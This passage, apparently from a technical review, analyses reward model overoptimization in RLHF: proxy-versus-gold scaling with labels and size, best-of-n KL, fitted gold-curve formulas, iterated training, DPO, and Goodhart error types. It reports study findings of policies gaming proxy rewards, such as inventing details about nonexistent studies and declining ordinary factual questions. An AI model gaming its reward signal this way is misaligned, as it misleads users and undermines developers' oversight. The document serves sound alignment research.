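| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 52.0% |

A proxy that gave each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.693. Three extra passes over the same comparisons reduced the loss by 0.002, while four times as much data reduced it by 0.031. The gold score after optimisation rose substantially with the extra data but didn't change with the extra passes. So the proxies were limited by the number of distinct comparisons they were trained on.

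### Later evidence on labels and size

The threshold of 2,000 probably reflects the models and data of 2022. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families of open models. Their gold score is the average of two 8B reward models' scores. Trained on only 3,000 comparisons, the Qwen proxies ordered 79.5% of held-out pairs correctly. This result isn't directly comparable with those from 2022, because Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with nearly tied gold scores, which left easier pairs.

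They also ran a label sweep with repeats, training 27 proxies in all: three families, three label counts and three seeds for each combination. For each proxy they measured what share of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. They call this the capture index and calculate it as

1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

with both scores in standard deviations. An index of 0.42 means that when the proxy score rises by one standard deviation, the gold score rises by only 0.58. At best-of-64 the average index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

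The fall from 0.42 to 0.17 is a reduction in finite-label error. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the proxy's "capacity", but only the labels changed, and each family's proxies had the same number of parameters at every label count. If each quadrupling of the labels removes the same fraction of the remaining finite-label error, the index would level off at about 0.10 with unlimited labels. That floor would be capacity error plus any extrapolation error that more labels can't remove. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.05 to 0.13, because the published figures have only two decimal places.

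Parameter counts are also an imperfect measure of capacity. With 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen proxies got 86.6% of held-out pairs right, against 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. The Qwen proxies matched the Llama ones with less than a sixth of the labels. Qwen's model is somewhat larger, with 1.7 billion parameters against roughly 1 billion, but its pretraining probably matters too, because a proxy that can already recognise good answers needs few comparisons to learn that the gold model rewards them.

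*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, has the most extensive recent sweep of proxy sizes. Its gold model is a 32B model fine-tuned to predict which of two short stories got more votes on Reddit. The proxies are judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that pick the better of two stories, all trained on the same pool of about 21,800 labelled pairs. The researchers then trained policies on the judges' choices and calculated each policy's Elo rating from the gold model's comparisons of the policies' stories.

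Across 16 combinations of judge and policy, policies gained about 136 Elo points with each doubling of the judge's size when the judge answered directly, and 116 points when it wrote out its reasoning first. A policy with a 136-point lead should win 69% of comparisons. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy it was training. But the trend has exceptions. Among the reasoning judges, the 8B one produced a slightly better policy than the 14B one, at 1,507 points against 1,451. Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once, so it is impossible to say whether that reversal is real. Every judge also had the same number of labels, 21,800, so the larger judges may have done better because they learned more from those labels, because they could represent the gold model more closely, or both.

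### Whether equal loss means equal robustness

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever combination of size and labels had produced that loss. If so, a developer could predict the outcome from validation loss alone, and separating the effects of size and labels would matter less. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at best-of-1,000 and found what they called weak evidence for the hypothesis.

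Later results make it doubtful that a reward model's accuracy generally predicts how well policies trained on it perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different results. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving their Qwen proxy fewer labels, until its accuracy on held-out pairs matched a Llama proxy's, at 79.8%. They then trained policies against both and asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. The two proxies' errors had rewarded very different behaviour. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 30% for those trained against the Llama proxy. But the Llama proxy's policies also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up.

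Raychev and colleagues found cases where the less accurate judge was better to train on. A 4B reasoning judge agreed with 79.2% of the gold labels after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet training on the earlier version produced the better policy. Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges at every size, but policies trained on direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings.

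The later experiments don't strictly refute the 2022 hypothesis, because they measured accuracy and changed the pretraining or the training method, while Gao and colleagues measured loss and compared proxies from one family trained with one method. Still, a developer choosing between real reward models usually faces those differences. Accuracy has the same weakness as the agreement rates in AlpacaFarm, since two proxies can reach the same accuracy with different shares of error from finite labels and limited capacity. There is no reason to expect the policy to exploit both proxies in the same way.

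### A law for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derive it from a simple mathematical model and test it with their 70B gold model.

In the mathematical model, there is a long list of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the list relevant. The gold model labels M pairs, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which prompt will come up. The initial policy ignores rewards when it picks a relevant response, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy can use the labels, but its KL divergence from the initial policy can be at most K nats on average. Its gain is its average reward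 minus μ. Whatever proxy and whatever method of optimisation it uses,

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where the logarithm is natural. The proof finds one limit from the divergence and another from the labels, and the smaller of the two applies.

**The limit from divergence.** Under the initial policy, the reward R of the chosen response has a normal distribution, so for any positive number t the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality connects this to the optimised policy. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old one plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Setting f = t(R − μ) gives

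t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it becomes gain ≤ σ√(2K). The square root appears because the number of nats required grows with the square of the gain. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by Δ requires Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a gain of two standard deviations requires 2 nats and a gain of four requires 8.

**The limit from labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gives μ on average. Any gain has to come from responses that are both relevant and among those compared, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of them, or settle for μ if they are all below average. Let Z be how far that choice exceeds μ. The exponential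 of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most

1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms gives t × (average of Z) ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The argument depends only on the number of responses the gold model has evaluated, so it would hold even if every comparison revealed the exact rewards of both responses. Noisy labels reveal less than that, so the same limit applies to them.

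Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near the upper limit. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives the complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response that its divergence budget allows. For large budgets, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so the guaranteed gain and the upper limit eventually differ by a factor of at most √2. With noisy labels, the policy can rank responses by how many comparisons they won, and the guarantee is the same for very large M.

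### A worked example

Let σ = 1 and p = 0.001, so one response in a thousand is relevant to any given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 600, and the label limit is √(2 log 601), or about 3.58 standard deviations. The table covers larger numbers of comparisons. Its third column gives the divergence at which the two limits are equal, and its last column the n at which best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence.

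| Comparisons | Label limit on the gain | Divergence at which it takes over | Best-of-n equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3.58 | 6.4 nats | about 1,600 |
| 3 million | 4.17 | 8.7 nats | about 16,000 |
| 30 million | 4.69 | 11.0 nats | about 160,000 |

The first tenfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by 0.59 standard deviations and the next by 0.52. Each increase also makes about 2.3 more nats of optimisation potentially useful. The paper's practical advice is therefore to increase the divergence budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who collects ten times as many labels without optimising further may gain little from them.

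These upper limits on the gain hold for any number of comparisons, but the theorem guarantees that some policy comes close to them only when p√(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.001, that takes 8 million comparisons.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues then tested whether real proxies follow the label part of the law. They trained 0.6B proxies on ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, making one pass over the data each time. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, where the divergence is about 8 nats, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score over that range.

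They fitted formulas of the form a + b × f(M) to these ten peaks, with a and b as free parameters. The table shows each formula's R², the share of the variation among the peaks that it accounts for.

| f(M) | R² for the 0.6B proxy |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Doubling the labels adds a modest amount to the peak, and later doublings add no more than earlier ones. With clean labels, larger proxies gave similar results. The √log M fit had an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. The fits hardly changed when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n sampling with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to favour high proxy scores and approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

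The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. √log M fits significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. For the smallest proxy, the difference in R² is 0.002, which isn't statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. The formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If both pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between those points. They also diverge slowly beyond that range. With a thousand times more labels, √log M predicts a further rise 85% as large as the one already measured, and log M predicts 111%.

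Those significance tests can't account for variation between training sets, because there was only one sequence of comparisons. Each larger dataset contains the smaller ones, and proxies of a given size started from the same weights. This makes the curve smoother than it would be with ten independent datasets, and how much the peaks would move with a new sequence of comparisons is unknown.

The experiment also changed the number of prompts and training updates along with the number of labels. The researchers increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, going from two prompts to 1,000. A proxy that has seen answers to only two prompts will probably do badly on 128 new ones however many comparisons it has, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The number of training updates rose from 1 to 500. Gao and colleagues' test of repeated passes suggests that updates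 matter less than data, but they didn't test anything as short as a single update. A cleaner design would keep all 1,000 prompts and vary the comparisons per prompt from 1 to 300, with extra passes over the smaller datasets to equalise the updates.

### How far the theory explains the result

In the mathematical model, the labels give no information about a response that the gold model never compared. None of the test responses in the experiment were in the proxies' training data, so the model, taken literally, predicts no gain. The proxies did improve the gold score, because they had learned features of good answers that carry over to new ones. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises between prompts. This is a reasonable way to keep the formula, but it means they can't measure p independently. The fitted constants a and b don't come from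 the theory either. The experiment therefore supports a slow, roughly logarithmic rise with the number of labels, but gives less support to the mechanism in the proof.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed is also approximate. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. This probably makes large gains harder to find than they would be if rewards were normally distributed.

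Proxy size doesn't appear in the formula, so the law describes error from limited labels. A proxy with too little capacity should eventually stop improving as labels are added. The law fits the 0.6B proxy well, with no clear sign of such a ceiling by 300,000 comparisons, even though the gold model is more than 100 times larger. But a slow approach to a ceiling would be hard to distinguish from √log M over this range, and the experiment has no proxy near 70 billion parameters to compare with the 0.6B one.

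The theory also can't explain a falling gold score. To show that a gain is achievable, the proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response by its posterior mean, the expected gold reward given all the labels. This proxy discounts weak evidence. Suppose gold rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One response has a raw estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and another has a raw estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their posterior means are 0.6 and 1.6, so the ideal proxy ranks the second response higher even though its raw estimate is lower.

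With such a proxy, a policy's expected proxy score equals its expected gold score. Allowing more divergence gives the policy more options, so its best expected proxy score can't fall, and neither can its expected gold score. Once the policy has used all the useful information in the labels, the gold score levels off. Aouad and colleagues warn that optimising beyond log(pM) risks overoptimization, but in their model it would leave the gold score unchanged. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a proxy that discounts its uncertain scores in this way, and the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured did fall.

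## Optimising against the proxy and reading the gold curve

The gold curve plots a policy's average gold score against the KL divergence as researchers optimise the policy against the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the curve's shape, one for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning. The formulas predict where the gold score peaks and how high it gets, but it is easy to infer too much from them.

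### Measuring best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, nobody has to measure the KL divergence, because it follows from n. Give each response a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the initial policy's responses that the proxy scores lower. A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n has density nu^(n−1), which crowds towards 1 as n grows. Its log ratio is therefore ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u over best-of-n responses is −1/n, so

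KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the intuition that best-of-n roughly keeps only the top 1/n of responses, which, if done exactly, would give a KL divergence of ln n nats from the original distribution.

The derivation assumes that the n samples are all different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

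For long answers, the formula is accurate because the policy almost never writes the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in 20 million, the error at n = 1,000 is below 0.1 nats, according to a bound from Beirami and colleagues. Short factual answers can easily be more probable than that. They propose an estimator that uses ε, the initial policy's probability of the chosen response, as well as n. It stays close to the formula when nε is small and levels off at ln(1/ε) when nε is large. Using it would compress the horizontal axis of a gold curve, but the gold score would still peak at the same n.

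Measuring the gold score at each n by repeating best-of-n sampling many times would waste most of the samples, so Gao and colleagues used an estimator from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser. It takes N samples for a prompt, considers every subset of size n, and averages the gold scores of the samples the proxy ranks highest in each subset. If the proxy ranks all the samples from 1 (worst) to N (best), the sample with rank i is the highest in a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the average of the gold scores, weighted by these fractions.

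Here is an invented case with four samples.

| Rank by proxy | Gold score | Weight for n = 1 | Weight for n = 2 | Weight for n = 3 | Weight for n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated gold score** | | **0.18** | **0.33** | **0.35** | **0.30** |

Four samples are enough to estimate a whole curve, including a decline at the end. The estimator is unbiased (right on average over repeated draws), but it is less precise at the right-hand end, where each prompt contributes a single response. Neighbouring points also share most of their samples, so the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise.

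### Measuring reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers use the policy's own responses during training to estimate the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

They write their formulas in terms of that square root, d = √KL, partly because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes to a policy. The square root also fits the limit σ√(2K) derived in the last section, under which the largest possible gain is proportional to d.

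### The two formulas

Let R be the gain in gold score over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues also interpret the two as different kinds of proxy error.

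The best-of-n gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the position of the peak, as the maximum gold score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain peaks there, at βd. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the distance is e times its value at the peak and the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

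Suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25, which takes n of about 1,400. At a KL of 25, the policy is back to its starting score. For comparison, suppose reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, also invented.

| KL | n needed for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
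| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | about 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | about 10²⁴ | far below 0 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | – | – | 0 |

The return to zero is a property of the formula that best-of-n experiments can't check, because drawing 200 billion samples for a prompt is impractical. Reinforcement learning can reach a KL of 403, where policies can be very bad.

### How well the formulas predict

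Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fit. This was a real prediction, since they had no data in that range when they chose the formula. But the extrapolation was fairly short, because taking sixty times as many samples increased d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

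The reinforcement learning formula had an easier test because the researchers chose it after seeing such curves. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and compared the fitted formula with the rest.

The proxy score was harder to model. It looks almost linear in d, but a linear fit was poor, and the attempted fits underestimated it at high KL. So there is a reliable formula for the gold score, but not for the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

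### The size of the proxy and the policy

When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. β fell as the proxy grew, for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, so β alone accounted for the differences.

A small change in β can greatly change where the gold reward peaks and how high it gets. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the best-of-n peak from a KL of 6.25 to 11 and raises it by a third. The same cut moves the reinforcement learning peak from a KL of 55 to 403 and doubles its height, because the formula for that peak has β in an exponent. A modest error in a fitted β would therefore make the predicted KL of a reinforcement learning peak almost useless.

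Policy size mattered much less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. They optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy faster. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy only models the human demonstrations it started from better, and that reinforcement learning reweights its responses in much the same way whatever its size.

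### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers often add a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalised policy gets a higher gold score than an unpenalised one at the same KL from the initial policy, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. They found that the gold score depended only on the KL reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL, and stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have given the same gold score.

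They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings that researchers choose by hand. In the forum discussion of the paper, they said they were less confident in this result than in their others, and that they had based it on seeing the gold curves overlap.

At the same KL, penalised policies scored higher on the proxy than unpenalised ones, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A commenter pointed out that the two kinds of training must therefore produce different policies that happen to get the same gold score. One author guessed that the additional steps a penalised run needs to reach a given KL "do something weird". The commenter also argued that the gold scores should differ if the proxy is very good, since a policy that scores higher on a close copy of the gold model should score higher on the gold model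 too.

If the result does generalise, a penalty is only another way to stop at a chosen distance, so the developer still has to know where the peak is.

### Ways to misread the curve

It is tempting to put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one plot and conclude that whichever peaks at the higher KL is safer. In the invented table, reinforcement learning is near its best at a KL of 25, where best-of-n has lost everything. But the two methods use up KL differently. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more of it both to improve the gold score and to damage it. (If the best-of-n formula overstates the divergence, the true difference is even larger.)

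Some of the divergence may be unrelated to quality. Suppose the initial policy starts 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and training makes it do so every time. That change adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of divergence without making the answers better or worse. A well-targeted change can affect quality much more while adding less divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but later reached the higher gold score.

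An experiment can also stop too soon. With the best-of-n coefficients above, a run that ended at n = 1,024 would show only a rising gold score. β is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. At n = 4, halving β to 0.1 changes the gain from 0.67 to 0.73, a difference that noise could easily hide, yet it doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, and show when the same is true as KL increases. If those conditions hold, a gold score that has risen and begun to fall won't recover, but one that is still rising may keep rising or later fall.

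Further optimisation can do harm even when the gold curve is flat, because any smooth curve is flat near its peak. In the example, the gain stays within 2% of its maximum from about n = 270 to n = 9,300, because the harm from exploiting the proxy roughly cancels the benefit of finding better responses. Someone who tested only that range might conclude that the proxy is robust. A flat curve could also mean that the policy has used up the information in the labels, the levelling-off that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* predicts for an ideal proxy, or that a KL penalty has stopped the policy from moving. Only pushing the policy further can distinguish these explanations.

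The reinforcement learning formula is wrong very close to the initial policy. Its slope increases without limit as d approaches zero, which implies that the first tiny step raises the gold reward extremely fast. Gao and colleagues point this out and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope at zero finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. Using a power of d instead also solves the problem, but it adds a third coefficient, and the best fits had exponents so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one. The flaw hardly matters for reading a peak at 50 nats, but it matters a lot for a prediction that Gao and colleagues make about repeated rounds of training.

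### Repeated rounds of labels

Developers can collect fresh labels as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, labellers compare them, and developers train a new proxy on these comparisons. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this helps.

Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

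R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd log k. With α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and d = 7.4, one round gains 1.48 and four rounds gain 3.53. The part of the loss that α captures is untouched.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. More rounds also mean shorter ones, and the formula is least reliable at short distances. Taken literally, it implies that splitting a fixed distance into enough rounds gives an unlimited gain. Gao and colleagues say that it can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, k, which they leave to further research.

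In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with the 7B AlpacaFarm gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 410-million-parameter policy. Each round added gold labels for 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They tried several ways of carrying data, proxies and policies from one round to the next, with eight random seeds for nearly every combination.

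Each round of the process narrowed the gap between the proxy and gold scores, though some overoptimization remained. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive at high KL in every variant that restarted the policy from its original weights. For most variants, the improvement flattened after three rounds.

That flattening only weakly supports the formula. It resembles log k, under which each round after the second adds less than the one before, but the most successful variant breaks both of the formula's assumptions. That variant trained each new proxy on all the labels collected so far, so the fourth proxy had four times as many as the first, which should change the coefficients. It also reset the policy to its original weights each round, so the distances didn't accumulate.

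Another variant used only the labels from the newest 1,000 prompts in each round and again restarted the policy. It did somewhat worse than pooling the labels but much better than a single round. Since the amount of data was the same, the benefit must have come largely from labelling responses that an optimised policy had written.

When each round continued from the last policy, as in the formula's scenario, the policies overoptimised again in the second round and had average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too uniform for further training to change them much. Starting from a point between the old and new weights worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

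This doesn't cleanly refute the formula either. The formula divides a fixed distance into short rounds, each of which can end well before the gold score falls, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length, and the damage began in the first round. A fair test would hold the total distance and the number of labels per round fixed, vary k, and compare the improvement with βd log k.

### Training directly on preferences

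Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate proxy reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The policy's log ratios then act as an implicit reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they used the win rate against the dataset's summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the models often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

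The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support using √KL as the horizontal axis but don't show which of the two formulas is better. Neither can be right far beyond the data, because both eventually give negative win rates, which are impossible.

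Overoptimization occurs even when the policy never searches for responses that a separate proxy overrates. Rafailov and colleagues explain this using an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels. In one label the first response is preferred to the second, and in the other the second is preferred to the first. A policy fits these labels perfectly if it gives the first two responses equally often, whether it gives each half the time or almost always gives the third, which appears in neither comparison.

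Model size mattered more here than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Under the same constraints, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO barely overoptimised at all. The two findings are compatible because researchers using a gold reward model can enlarge the policy without changing the proxy, whereas in DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger proxies are less prone to overoptimisation.

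## Which kinds of error the gold curve contains

If gold reward model experiments captured only noise-like error and error from limited capacity, those two kinds of error would have to explain the whole gold curve, including its fall. Ordinary noise can't make the gold score fall, and limited capacity does so only under further conditions.

### Independent noise

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is the gold score plus noise. Let X be a response's gold score and Z the noise, both measured from their averages under the initial policy, so the proxy score is P = X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected gold score of a response with proxy score P is then kP, where

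k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

A quick way to see this is to look at the leftover, X − kP. Its covariance with P is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. Since X and P are jointly normal, zero covariance means that the leftover is independent of P, so it averages zero at every proxy score. The result therefore holds for any policy that selects responses by proxy score alone:

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

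If the gold reward has variance 1 and the proxy's noise has variance 0.5, the gold reward's share of the proxy variance, k, is two thirds, so a proxy gain of 3 comes with a gold gain of 2. Best-of-n sampling would need about 85 samples to reach that proxy gain. The other third of the gain is noise, because responses with high proxy scores tend to be ones whose scores the noise raised.

The formula is exact if both the gold score and the noise are normal. Gao and colleagues show that it also holds approximately if the gold score is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that real gold scores are somewhat skewed. But as long as the noise is normal and independent, the expected gold score rises with the proxy score whatever the distribution of gold scores, because a higher proxy score makes higher gold scores relatively more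 likely. The skew can change how fast the expected gold score rises.

In the experiments, the gold score falls while the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates their assumptions or some other kind of error is present. In either case, the curve contains some error other than ordinary noise.

Adding capacity error isn't enough by itself to support the claim. Suppose the small proxy can detect clarity but not sound reasoning, and the gold model rewards both equally. If the two vary independently, selecting for clarity raises the gold score by exactly as much as the proxy score and leaves the soundness of the reasoning at its average. The policy misses some possible gains but loses nothing. The gold score falls only if clearer responses eventually have worse reasoning, for instance because the policy has limited space and uses it all for clarity.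 Gao and colleagues cite a model of this kind by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which optimizing a proxy that ignores some features can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited losses.

### Noise with heavy tails

Independent noise can make the gold score fall if it has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose a proxy scores responses perfectly, except that a glitch adds an enormous random amount to the score of one response in 10,000, regardless of quality. As n grows, best-of-n sampling picks better responses until the samples include a glitched one. It then picks the glitched response, whose expected quality is only average.

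| n | Chance of a glitch among the samples | Average gold gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for selecting responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average gold score of the selected responses returns to that of the initial policy if the error is independent of the gold score and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is light enough and the gold score has no upper limit, the average grows without limit instead.

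Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Suppose one response in t³ from the reference policy has an error greater than t. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in just 1% of its responses raises its proxy score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Errors above a million are far rarer under the reference policy, but producing them in one response in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach any proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and essentially no improvement in true quality.

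El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure does not help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Since random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences that maximized Starling's score. The best sequence they found was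 very improbable under the Llama model, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by more than 13 nats. The policy would gain less than 0.03 in reward.

This evidence about the gold curve is indirect, because the tests measured the scores of ordinary reward models rather than the difference between a proxy and a gold model. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails, and that OpenAI's models might have had them even if the public ones didn't.

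The proxy scores that Gao and colleagues measured make the second possibility less likely. As n rises from 1,000 to 60,000, the expected best score increases by about 30% if scores are normally distributed, but nearly quadruples if they are heavy-tailed, with one response in t³ scoring above t. The observed best-of-n proxy scores were close to linear in √KL, with a slight downward bend, and √KL also increases by about 30% over that range. If a heavy-tailed error had dominated the selection, the proxy score would have risen much faster.

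### Extrapolation error

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors behind the fall depend on the gold score, because responses that the proxy greatly overrates tend to be bad ones. Gao and colleagues had already proposed extrapolation error, which they class as extremal Goodhart, as an explanation. They expected it to be the main cause of the fall and mostly responsible for β, the coefficient in their formulas that lowers the gold score.

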